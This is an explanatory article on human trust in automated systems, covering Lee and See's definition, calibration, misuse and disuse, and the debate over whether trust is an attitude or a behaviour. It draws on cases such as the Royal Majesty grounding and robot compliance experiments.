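# Informed, uninformed and naive trust in automated systems

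## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that a machine will help them reach a goal, when they cannot be sure that it will and could lose something if it does not. The machine may be an autopilot, a driver aid, a robot, a diagnostic program or an AI model. Research on the subject developed around aircraft and factories, where people have repeatedly relied on equipment that was failing or refused equipment that would have helped. People who trust a machine also differ in how well they understand it. Some know what it can and cannot do, some know that they do not know, and some have never considered that it might fail.

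Everyday speech blurs the differences between reliance, trust, reliability and trustworthiness. Suppose a driver has used her car's camera-based lane keeping on the same commute for two years without trouble. One evening she drives into fog and leaves it on. Her reliance is the observable act of letting the car steer, and her trust is her expectation that it will hold the lane. Reliability is the system's record over some set of drives, which here is excellent. Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for this task in these conditions, and a camera in fog may have very little of it. Because the record averages two years of mostly clear weather, it looks the same that evening as it did in the morning, even if the fog has made the system unfit to steer.

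Real drivers have faced a similar situation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to detect its surroundings. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect that glare or something in the air had impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The defect was still an allegation at that point. Crash records can establish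 that drivers were relying on a system, by showing that it was running, and can provide some evidence of its trustworthiness, but it is much harder to find out what the drivers expected of it.

### Lee and See's definition

In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, lists this definition among the most common in work on robots and autonomous systems.

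Uncertainty belongs in the definition because people need trust when their knowledge is incomplete. If the driver could inspect every steering command before the car carried it out, she would not need to trust it. Nobody can inspect a complex machine that closely, and Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when full understanding is impractical and when situations arise that no procedure covers. Trust then takes the place of supervision. Lee and See note that trust matters less in stable organisations that run on fixed procedures.

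The argument that trust involves vulnerability comes from research on organisations. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another. Lee and See draw from this definition the point that whoever delegates a task accepts a risk. A bystander may be as confident as the driver that the car will stay in its lane. But the bystander loses nothing if it drifts and so is only making a forecast, while the driver is also depending on the car for her safety.

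The definition also ties trust to a goal, so the same person can trust a car to follow a motorway but not to handle a junction. It separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which also depends on workload, time pressure and the effort of switching a system on.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into three bases, which Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1992. One is performance, which is what the system does, including its present and past operation, its reliability and predictability, and how well it achieves the operator's goals. The driver's two uneventful years are performance information.

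Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A driver who knows that the car uses a camera to find the painted lane lines can work out, without having tried it, that the camera may not detect the lines when she can't see them.

Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the current use is one they intended. If the driver has read that the designers meant the feature for clear, well-marked roads, she can tell that it isn't meant for fog, even if she doesn't know how it works. In trust between people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, the other party's goodwill. A lane-keeping system has no goodwill, so trust based on purpose depends on its designers. Lee and See point out that it often depends on whether anyone has told the operator what the designers intended.

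Of the three bases of trust, past performance is the least reliable guide to new conditions. A system's good record in clear weather is weak evidence of how it will perform in fog, but a driver who knows how the system works or what it was designed to do can anticipate problems in conditions she has never met. People also infer one basis from another. They watch what a machine does and guess how it works, or they learn how it works and estimate how well it will perform. Lee and See suggest that trust is stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one. Their evidence comes mostly from relationships between people, but they think this difference helps explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others.

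### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation when one should not, and disuse as failing to rely on it when one should.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is an unusually well-documented case of misuse. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable of its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second in a chart room behind the main console, and from then on its screen showed "DR" and "SOL" in very small characters.

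The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for the marker that flagged the data as invalid, so the autopilot went on steering by the estimate. Another alarm, set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres, might have caught the error. After the switch, though, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly while wind and sea pushed the ship about 17 miles off its track.

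The officers plotted their position every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. An independent radio navigation receiver, the Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. On the last evening the chief officer identified a radar echo as the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water dead ahead, but he only acknowledged the reports and took no action. The ship ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket at 22:25 on June 10. Nobody was hurt,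 and the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. Lee and See, who cite the case, say the ship drifted for 24 hours, but the NTSB found that the crew missed the error for more than 34.

The GPS had worked reliably for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded from this that they no longer needed a second source of position. Once the cable parted, that record was no longer a guide to the receiver's trustworthiness. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB put the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in its statement of probable cause, but it also blamed the company's training and the design of the bridge system. The company had never bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. "Misuse" therefore describes what the officers did, but not how much of the fault was theirs.

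Disuse seldom causes an accident that can be investigated, but researchers could count it in the case of lane departure warning, which alerts a driver whose car is drifting over the line. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found that many drivers switched the feature off. In IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, the researcher Ian Reagan explained that the alerts can go off fairly often in ordinary driving when there is no danger, and that beeps seem to annoy people more than vibrations do. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous event is. As a hypothetical example, if one lane drift in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 99% of the dangerous drifts but also sounds for 5% of the harmless ones, then about 50 of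 every 51 alarms are false.

IIHS researchers found that lane departure warning cut relevant crashes by 11% and relevant injury crashes by 21%. One of them, Jessica Cicchino, estimated that the benefit would have been larger if drivers had left the feature on. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for service. Lane systems were on in 87% of them, compared with 51% in an earlier study. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* credits carmakers with largely solving the problem of annoying alerts. A driver can expect a warning to catch every real drift and still switch it off because the beeping is unbearable, so disuse alone is poor evidence of low trust.

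### Calibration and overtrust

Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See show this on a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it, where trust exceeds what the system's trustworthiness warrants. Lee and See call the region below the diagonal "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer because distrust can also mean a settled expectation that a system will fail or do harm. The graph is schematic. It assumes that trust and capability share a common scale, but questionnaire scores and failure rates do not.

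A person's trust in a system can be about right on average but badly wrong in some conditions. For example, a lane-keeping system might deserve 95 points of trust out of 100 in clear weather and 20 in fog, while a driver gives it 85 in both. Over a year with few foggy days, her average is close to correct, but she overtrusts the system badly whenever there is fog. Lee and See have two further terms for this problem. Her trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces little or no change in trust. It also has low temporal specificity, because it does not follow changes in capability from one moment to the next. (Functional specificity is the matching idea for parts of a system, such as trusting one mode of an autopilot more than another.) The Royal Majesty's officers had the same problem, as their confidence in the GPS seems to have been no lower after the cable came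 loose than before.

Lee and See's graph plots trust against capability alone. Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard, whose definition Aroyo and colleagues quote, describe overtrust as underestimating risk, meaning the chance that the robot will fail, the loss that failure would bring, or both. Suppose a driver correctly believes that her car will fail to detect an obstacle once in 1,000 foggy trips, and assumes that the failure would only mean replacing a $500 bumper. She thinks her expected loss is 50 cents a trip. If the likely result is a collision that costs $500,000, her expected loss is actually $500 a trip. She judges the car's capability correctly, which puts her on Lee and See's diagonal, but she overtrusts the car by Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's definition. Their definition fits better with trustworthiness as fitness for a given task, because a failure rate that is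 tolerable in a parking aid may be intolerable at motorway speed.

The definition of overtrust remains unsettled. Aroyo and colleagues report that participants at a 2020 workshop on the subject struggled to state necessary and sufficient conditions for it, and agreed only that it involves expecting more of a system than it can deliver. They distinguish overtrust from complacency, a lapse of vigilance, because someone who overtrusts actively assumes the system has a capability it lacks. Overtrust also differs from misuse, which is an act rather than a state of mind. For example, a driver who would leave lane-keeping on in any fog overtrusts it even in clear weather, but misuses it only when driving in fog with it on.

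Calibration describes how much a person trusts a system, but not what that trust is based on. On a clear day, two drivers may both trust the same car the right amount, one because she knows what its cameras can see and the other because he has never considered that a car could make a mistake. No standard source defines terms for these differences, so the following are working definitions. Informed trust is based on evidence of what the system can do, where it fails and the consequences of failure. Uninformed trust lacks that evidence, but the person recognises that the system may fail. A person with naive trust does not treat failure as a real possibility, whatever evidence they have.

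## Whether trust is an attitude or a behaviour

The working definitions of informed, uninformed and naive trust all describe what a person knows or believes about a system, so they assume that trust is a state of mind. Some researchers instead define trust as what people do. If they are right, two drivers who leave lane keeping on for the same journey trust their cars equally, whatever each knows about the system.

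### Attitude, willingness and action

If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See maintain, a driver who expects her car to stay in its lane trusts it even when it is parked. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness is closer to action than an attitude is. A driver who thinks highly of lane keeping but would never let a car steer has the attitude without the willingness. Lee and See call Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition the most widely used, and counted 203 citations of the article by April 2003.

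On the behavioural view, to trust a machine is to rely on it. Lee and See found versions of this view in work by Morton Deutsch and Joachim Meyer, who defined trust by the risk people's actions expose them to. Robotics researchers have not settled on one view. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed recent experiments with robots and found that the most cited definitions came from Lee and See and from Peter Hancock and colleagues. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Hancock and colleagues define it as a form of reliance or a willingness to accept suggestions.

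To sort out the disagreement, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver believes that her car has held its lane for two years. She evaluates that belief, partly by feeling, and comes to expect that the car will hold its lane tonight. She decides to use the lane-keeping feature on the motorway and presses the button. The chain can break at any point. She might trust the car but prefer to drive, or she might intend to use the feature but have no time to switch it on in heavy traffic. Lee and See keep trust and reliance apart because researchers who call the button press "trust" will mistake the effects of traffic for a change in what the driver thinks of her car.

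The difference between defining trust as an attitude and defining it as a willingness is largely one of terminology. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) compared the two definitions and found that both include an attitude that contributes to a willingness, but differ in which of the two they call trust. The researchers call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention to use the system. In their model, people form this intention by comparing the outcomes they expect with and without the system's help. Unlike proponents of the behavioural view, they distinguish trust from use, because workload or a wrongly configured system can stop someone who fully intends to use it.

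### Trust as a belief about risk

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) define trust in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* as a belief that the other party "will act in a manner that mitigates the trustor's risk" when the trustor has put something at risk. They prefer "belief" to "attitude" and "risk" to "vulnerability" because they wanted a definition a robot could compute with.

Their model comes from game theory. A person first chooses whether to depend on a machine, and the machine then either succeeds or fails. The value to the person is *a* if they depend on the machine and it succeeds, *b* if they don't depend on it, and *c* if they depend on it and it fails. The situation calls for trust only if *a* > *b* > *c*. The person must also have a real alternative, so that *b* stays about the same whatever the machine does, and must think success likely enough. The risk is the probability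 of failure *p* multiplied by the possible loss, or *p* × (*a* − *c*). The person compares this risk with their aversion to risk.

Suppose a driver values a trip with working lane keeping at 10, a trip on which she steers herself at 6, and a trip on which the car drifts into a barrier at −90. The possible loss from letting the car steer is 10 − (−90) = 100. If she puts the chance of failure at 2%, the risk is 2% of 100, or 2, and letting the car steer is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to her on average, which is more than 6. At 4% the two options are equal, and above that she would do better to steer.

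Wagner and colleagues tested the conditions by asking 128 people online whether a character's choice in a short story indicated trust. Participants agreed with the model in 93% of responses to stories that met the conditions, but in only 66% of responses to stories that did not. Participants seem to have invented reasons to see trust when a story was unlike anything in ordinary life. The requirement of a real alternative matters most for the behavioural view. Wagner and colleagues warn that an observer may take a choice as a sign of trust when the person felt there was no other option.

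### The case for the behavioural view

A car's computer can log every time the driver takes the wheel, but not what he expects to happen, because expectations are private. Law and Scheutz favour objective measures for a similar reason, since these let researchers study how people actually treat a robot without relying on people's speculation about their own motives. Yet questionnaires were still the main way of measuring trust in the 33 experimental papers that Law and Scheutz reviewed, all from 2018 and 2019.

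Accidents also result from actions. The Royal Majesty would still have run aground if its officers had privately doubted the GPS but steered by it anyway. Someone whose job is to prevent groundings therefore has good reason to care more about what officers do than about how they feel.

The weakness of self-reports also supports the behavioural view. Wagner and colleagues report that after one experiment in which a robot guided people through a smoke-filled building, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, so they seem to have inferred their trust from what they had just done. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) reviewed the questionnaires on trust in automation and found that validation was uneven and that researchers tended to write new scales, which makes results hard to compare. Wisniewski and colleagues add that many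 scales mix questions about trust with questions about its possible causes, such as whether the person understands what an algorithm should do.

These arguments don't show that trust is a behaviour. Acts are visible and cause accidents, which is a reason to study them, but they already have a name, reliance. Unreliable self-reports show only that trust is hard to measure. Pain questionnaires have faults too, and nobody concludes from them that pain is the same thing as limping. The 81% figure even counts against the behavioural view. If people infer their trust from their behaviour, a match between what they say and what they do is not independent evidence that trust caused the behaviour.

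### How researchers measure behaviour

Law and Scheutz sort the behavioural measures in robot studies into four groups. Researchers count how often a person takes over from the robot. They ask whether the person would give a task to a robot or a human. They look for changes in conduct, such as how much room a pedestrian leaves for a self-driving car. They also record whether the person complies with the robot's advice or instructions. In one compliance study, people moved blindly through a maze following a robot's directions, and the researchers timed how long they kept obeying as it became obvious that the robot was leading them in a circle.

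People may take over from a machine more often even if their expectations of it have not changed. In a driving-simulator study that Law and Scheutz describe, participants who believed that a crash would give them a small electric shock took control from the car more often, although the car's performance did not vary. They said this was because they did not trust it. But the experimenters had changed only the consequence of a crash, so these participants may have thought a crash no more likely than the others did and taken over because they had more to lose. On Wagner's definition, a worse consequence raises the risk and may change a person's decision. On the behavioural view, the same participants trusted the car less. The number of takeovers is consistent with both explanations.

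Another measure of trust is how often people check a machine's output. The officers on the Royal Majesty plotted the ship's position every hour, and an observer who counted the plots would have called them vigilant. But the officers copied the positions from the GPS, so the plots could not test whether the GPS was right. To interpret a check, an observer has to know which sources of information the person compared.

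Economists measure trust between people with the trust game, also called the investor-trustee game. In a common version, the sender has $10 and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes $6, the receiver gets $18. The sender ends up with $13 if the receiver returns $9, and with $4 if the receiver returns nothing. Economists treat the amount passed as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. A purely selfish receiver would keep everything, and a sender who expected this would pass nothing, but in experiments people regularly pass sizeable sums. The game gives a precise dollar figure, but a sender may pass $6 because she expects a return, likes to gamble, or is glad to give a stranger money.

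Wagner and colleagues had a small humanoid robot play the sender, with chips worth $5 each, against an experimenter in various costumes. When dressed as a firefighter, the experimenter followed a script and returned everything in the sixth round, to signal trust that the robot would invest more next time. When the robot's program tested for this signal, the robot raised its investment to four chips, and both players then earned six chips a round. Without the test, the robot's investment fell to one chip, and it earned four chips a round to the human's two. The robot could infer trust from this act only because the script had made full repayment a sign of trust. Someone without a script might repay everything out of generosity or confusion.

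### Reliance without trust

People often rely on machines they do not trust because the alternative is worse. Wagner and colleagues asked people online to find their way out of a maze on a screen, with or without a robot guide. They paid about $2, plus a $1 bonus for a quick exit. After a poor guide had slowed them down in a first maze, participants tended to report a loss of trust, but many still chose the robot for a second. Those who chose it despite not trusting it said it was better than no guidance. The researchers then presented the maze as an emergency in which participants had 30 seconds to find the exit and "survive". After one failure, use of the robot fell by 50%, compared with 30% in the bonus version, and matched participants' reported trust much more closely. How closely behaviour followed trust therefore depended on what people thought they could lose, even though the danger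 was simulated.

Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Of the fifteen participants who identified it as a possible bomb threat, thirteen let it in anyway. A researcher who defined trust as compliance would have to say that these thirteen people trusted a robot they suspected of carrying a bomb.

Heavy workload can also lead people to rely on automation they do not trust. A pilot dealing with an engine failure may leave the autopilot on despite her doubts because she has no attention to spare for flying by hand. A warehouse worker may follow routing software he considers useless because his manager insists on it. A doctor may accept a diagnostic program's advice against her own judgement because she could be blamed for overruling it if the patient does badly. In each case, a log of the person's behaviour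 would show steady reliance. If the workload eased, the manager relented or the hospital changed its rules on blame, that reliance might quickly stop without any change in trust.

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) looked for such reasons by asking people, "Why did you comply?" Researchers often ask instead whether people followed a robot because they trusted it, which encourages them to say yes. The team showed 46 people videos of two robots, one with a partly human shape and one that was little more than a box on wheels. In different scenes, the robot told the viewer to follow it during a fire alarm, hand over identification, or unplug a cable from another robot that it said had malfunctioned.

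In the fire scene, 93% of participants said they would obey the human-shaped robot, compared with 79% for the box. For the cable, the order reversed, with 66% for the human-shaped robot and 88% for the box. Some viewers mentioned trust. Others said that the larger robot's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman, or that the small one was cute, and some drew on things they had seen in the media or had made up about the scene. Because participants watched videos and said what they would do, the percentages measure stated intentions, not behaviour. The reasons are still useful, since a person can obey a robot because it looks like a policeman without having formed a view about whether it knows the way out.

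### Trust without reliance

The main reason people don't use a machine they trust is confidence in their own skill. Lee and Moray studied this in 1994, and Razin and Feigh credit them with helping to establish a two-question scale on which people rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task themselves. Razin and Feigh say the approach has been validated and replicated many times. It assumes that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise work by hand.

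A rally driver might rate her trust in her car's lane keeping at 80 out of 100 and in her own steering at 95, so she steers herself. A nervous beginner who rates the same system at 50 and himself at 30 lets the car steer. A measure based on use would rank the beginner's trust above the rally driver's, although he trusts the car much less. Wisniewski and colleagues make the same point with a car's navigation system. A driver may sincerely say that it finds the best route in rush hour, yet stay on his usual road because he expects to do well enough there.

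Low self-confidence can also lead to bad decisions, even when a person judges the machine accurately. In another of Wisniewski and colleagues' examples, an outdated navigation system suggests back roads that may fill with traffic, while the usual motorway would get the driver to work slightly early. A driver who judges the system correctly may still follow it because he underestimates his own ability to find the way. Better information about the system would not correct that mistake.

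Wagner's definition fits these cases less well than Lee and See's. Taken literally, it requires that the person has already put something at risk, so the rally driver who steers for herself does not trust her car, however well she thinks of it. Her trust is better described as an attitude, which exists before any decision and may never lead to one.

### The faulty home robot

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that produced both kinds of evidence, ratings and acts, and the two disagreed. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a realistic home setting. In the scenario, each was visiting a friend to make lunch, but the friend had not arrived and the friend's robot assistant received the visitor. For one group, the robot carried out the visitor's selections correctly and moved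 smoothly to its destination. For the other, it got a selection wrong and sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

The robot then made some odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, and to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe. Finally, it gave the visitor the password to log in to the friend's account. The researchers measured trust behaviourally by compliance with the requests and subjectively by questionnaires.

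Visitors who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but the two groups did not differ in their willingness to do what it asked. The type of request did matter, for instance whether its effects could be undone. With only 40 participants, the experiment might have missed a modest effect of the errors on compliance. But the errors clearly lowered the ratings, and on the behavioural view this has nothing to do with trust, because people who comply equally trust equally. Under Lee and See's distinction, the errors lowered trust and something else kept compliance up.

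Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, examined the visitors' written explanations for why they had complied. Twenty-six of the 40 described simply taking orders, which the researchers labelled "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or would not normally behave like this, and six expressed regret. An answer could count in more than one category. More than eight may have complied because of the experiment, as nobody had asked directly about its influence. Some visitors treated the robot as an extension of the researcher, and some mentioned Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter instructed people to give what they thought were electric shocks. One visitor expected a robot "to always give me the right answer", which comes close to naive trust.

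Aroyo and colleagues present the experiment as an example of overtrust. That is doubtful, because visitors who had seen the robot's errors gave it lower ratings for them. The requests also may not have tested trust at all. A reviewer of the original paper objected that trust requires people to have something at stake, and the letters, plant and laptop belonged to a friend who existed only in the story. Salem and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and note that an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger. Even if one did, participants might feel safe because they knew a university was running it.

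### One act, several grounds

Some recent criticism goes further and questions whether people trust robots at all. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) draws on sociological accounts in which trust between people involves mutual commitment, the possibility of betrayal, deference to the other person's judgement, and a right to make demands. A robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray them for its own gain. On this account, much robotics research on "trust" is about reliance, which Wacquez and colleagues define as treating the robot as a dependable tool while remaining the judge of what it does. Reliance in this sense includes an attitude as well as an act.

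The objection works well against treating a robot as a friend, but less well against Lee and See's definition. The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their GPS receiver in Lee and See's sense, even though a receiver cannot betray anyone. Wacquez and colleagues themselves look for a middle ground, in which trust is a practical way of engaging with things that comes before reflection. This describes a driver who has never considered that his car might fail, but not one who has studied the limits of its camera. Wacquez and colleagues also criticise the field's dependence on tightly scripted experiments, often with online videos, which reveal little about how trust grows or breaks down in ordinary settings.

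Longer observation in ordinary settings would help with some of the problems of behavioural measurement. A defender of the behavioural view might argue that one evening's driving reveals little, but that a record of what someone does in fog and sunshine, at high and low stakes, and with and without an alternative would capture everything worth knowing about trust. Such a record would show that the warehouse worker stops using the software as soon as his manager leaves. But to decide which conditions to vary, researchers would still need a theory of what people believe and want. The record would also come too late to predict what a driver will do the first time she drives in fog.

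Suppose three drivers have informed, uninformed and naive trust respectively. Each leaves lane keeping on for an hour on a clear motorway and touches the wheel only when the car prompts them. Every behavioural measure gives them the same score, and on this road all three may be right to let the car steer. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what they know about the system and what they think could go wrong, preferably before the drive, so that they cannot base their answers on what they have just done.

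## How the three kinds of trust differ

Those three drivers differ in whether they have evidence of what the car can do, where it fails and what harm a failure could do, and in whether they treat failure as a real possibility. Drivers who treat failure as a real possibility have informed trust if they have that evidence and uninformed trust if they don't. Drivers who don't treat failure as a real possibility have naive trust, even if they have the evidence.

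### Earlier uses of the labels

The closest published set of terms comes from nursing research. Robinson (2016), in *Trust, Health Care Relationships, and Chronic Illness*, combined four earlier studies of families living with chronic illness into a three-stage theory, which she and Sally Thorne first proposed in 1988. Families begin with naive trust, move to distrust, and may arrive at informed trust.

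At the start, families entrusted the ill person entirely to professionals. They did as they were told and waited for someone to involve them, assuming that doctors and nurses shared their view of what was best. But the families wanted a life as normal as possible, while the hospitals concentrated on treating disease. One mother, whose son had a progressive neurological disorder and used a wheelchair, recalled a doctor who wanted to give the boy "nice straight feet". She asked whether her son would be able to walk on them, and the doctor said he never would. In Lee and See's terms, the families had been wrong about the professionals' purpose. Some families lost their trust slowly and others after a single incident, and they came to distrust the professionals.

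Robinson and Thorne called the families' early trust naive because it rested on unrealistic beliefs, and Robinson adds that the families did not recognise any risk. The working definition of naive trust requires only that the person does not recognise the risk. A driver can have unrealistic beliefs about how well his car's sensors work in fog and still know that they may fail, so his trust is not naive in this sense. Robinson also has no category for uninformed trust. Her families came to distrust the hospital once they saw that they were at risk and still lacked information. But a passenger who knows just as little about an unfamiliar airline may board its plane, accept that something could go wrong, and trust it anyway. Robinson's kinds of trust are also stages that follow one another, while the working kinds have no fixed order. An operator can have informed trust after training and naive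 trust years later.

*Trust relations in the ‘new’ NHS* (Calnan and Rowe, 2006), a paper on Britain's National Health Service, contrasts informed trust with "embodied" trust, which grows out of a long relationship with a family doctor. Calnan and Rowe suggest that a patient with informed trust uses information to calculate whether trust is warranted, weighs the risks, and may be sceptical about other people's intentions. A patient with embodied trust goes by reputation and does not question the doctor's altruism. They offered this as a framework for future research, not as a finding. Their idea of informed trust includes scepticism and an active role in decisions, which the working definition does not require. Suppose a patient has seen the same doctor for twenty years and knows which complaints he diagnoses well and which he tends to miss. She has good evidence about him, but Calnan and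 Rowe might class her trust as embodied.

In work on legal systems, informed trust depends partly on conditions other than what the person knows or believes. Economou, in *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems*, presents four principles that a committee of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, used to define informed trust in AI for courts and lawyers: evidence that the system is effective, competence in the people who operate it, accountability for what it does, and transparency about why it behaves as it does. The committee wanted principles that were each necessary and together sufficient. A court could satisfy all four and still have a judge who has looked at none of the evidence and believes the software cannot be wrong. Her trust would be naive by the working definitions. Economou applies the word "uninformed" to adopting or avoiding AI without evidence,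 rather than to trust.

### Justified, warranted and well-placed trust

Robert Hoffman and colleagues, who study how people work with intelligent machines, distinguish justified from unjustified trust, roughly by whether the person has good reason for it. They also describe default trust, roughly the trust people start with before they have thought much about the machine. Default trust resembles naive trust, but someone who starts out trusting a machine may readily agree, if asked, that it could fail. Justified trust is broader than informed trust. A tourist who takes a foreign city's metro because millions of people ride it safely has a good reason to trust it, but may have no idea how it fails.

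Alon Jacovi and colleagues call trust in AI warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They test this by asking whether the person's trust would change if someone made the system more or less trustworthy. The driver who leaves lane keeping on in fog seems to fail this test, because the car has become less fit to steer but she still trusts it as much.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to place trust well rather than to trust more. This means trusting those who are trustworthy and refusing trust to those who are not. Whether trust is well placed therefore depends on the recipient as well as on the judgement of the person who gives it.

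*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes whether a system is trustworthy from whether a person has good reasons for trusting or distrusting it. A patient might trust an excellent doctor only because the doctor is a distant friend of her sister-in-law, or trust an excellent medical AI only because it is convenient. She gets the right medicine in both cases, but the article objects to the habit of trusting without scrutiny because she will probably trust bad doctors and bad systems the same way. A patient may also trust a bad system for what looks like a good reason. For example, Watson for Oncology, an adviser on cancer treatment, suggested overly aggressive therapies. A user who saw it make one recommendation in line with medical guidelines might have trusted it with other patients, which could have been dangerous.

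"Informed", "uninformed" and "naive" describe what a person knows and expects. Unlike "justified", "warranted" and "well-placed", which express approval, they leave open whether it would be better to trust the machine more, less or not at all. For example, the patient who trusts a medical AI for its convenience has uninformed trust if she thinks it might be wrong and naive trust if she doesn't. The article calls her trust misplaced in both cases.

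### The basis of trust and its amount

The three kinds of trust differ in what the trust is based on, so naive trust can be calibrated by luck. Suppose a home robot counts out tablets and makes one mistake in 100,000 doses. A man who has never imagined that a machine could miscount rates his trust in it at 100 out of 100 on a questionnaire, which is about right. He would have given the same rating to a robot that made one mistake in every 50 doses.

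The amount of trust depends partly on its basis. Naive trust is always high, because anyone who expects a machine to do badly is treating failure as a real possibility. Naive trust can therefore be calibrated only when the machine almost never fails at the task. Uninformed trust can be at any level, and a cautious guess may be accurate.

People whose trust is informed can also be let down. Suppose a driver correctly believes that her car's lane keeping fails once in 1,000 trips, and she uses it for 500 trips. The probability that she experiences at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, even though she judged the car accurately.

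The kinds of trust should differ in how they change after a failure. If a driver's estimate of the failure rate comes from 10 failures in 10,000 test trips, one more failure raises it only from 0.10% to 0.11%. A driver with naive trust has no estimate to adjust, so a single failure completely contradicts what he expected. This fits Robinson's account, in which families who discovered their mistake permanently lost their naive trust in the hospital. However, her evidence concerns trust in people and institutions, and an owner has less cause to feel betrayed by a car.

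### Four hard cases

People can treat failure as a real possibility without thinking about it at the time, because this is a standing belief that shows when something prompts it. Most people don't think about failure when they step into a lift, and if that alone made their trust naive, the term would apply to nearly everyone and be useless. The typical passenger takes the stairs in a fire, knows what the alarm button is for, and would get out if the cabin lurched. Her trust is uninformed because she can't say what holds lifts up or how they fail, even though she has ridden in them thousands of times. A passenger who would stay in a juddering cabin because he believes lifts don't break has naive trust.

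The lift passenger may also believe that she could get stuck between floors but never consider that the doors could close on her arm. Her trust is then uninformed with respect to getting stuck and naive with respect to the doors. Similarly, a driver may expect lane keeping to switch itself off on a sharp bend, with a chime, but never imagine that it could steer smoothly towards a barrier. In the two-question test, the question about failure therefore has to specify a particular way of failing, as well as the three parts of trust that philosophers often describe: the party who trusts, the party trusted and the task.

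In the next case, a patient about to have an operation trusts the surgical robot only because her surgeon chose it. Economou argues that people trust surgeons and pilots because they know these professionals have met rigorous standards, and he counts this as informed trust in their competence. But the patient's evidence about the surgeon is not yet evidence about the robot. If the surgeon has explained which steps the robot performs, how often surgeons have to abandon it partway through, and what happens to the patient then, she has second-hand evidence about the robot and her trust in it can be informed. If the surgeon has said only that it is the best machine available, her trust in the robot is uninformed, even if her trust in the surgeon is informed. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* allows patients who can't assess a system to rely on a regulator's approval instead, which makes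 the line between informed and uninformed trust harder to draw. The question of how much evidence is enough applies to informed trust in general.

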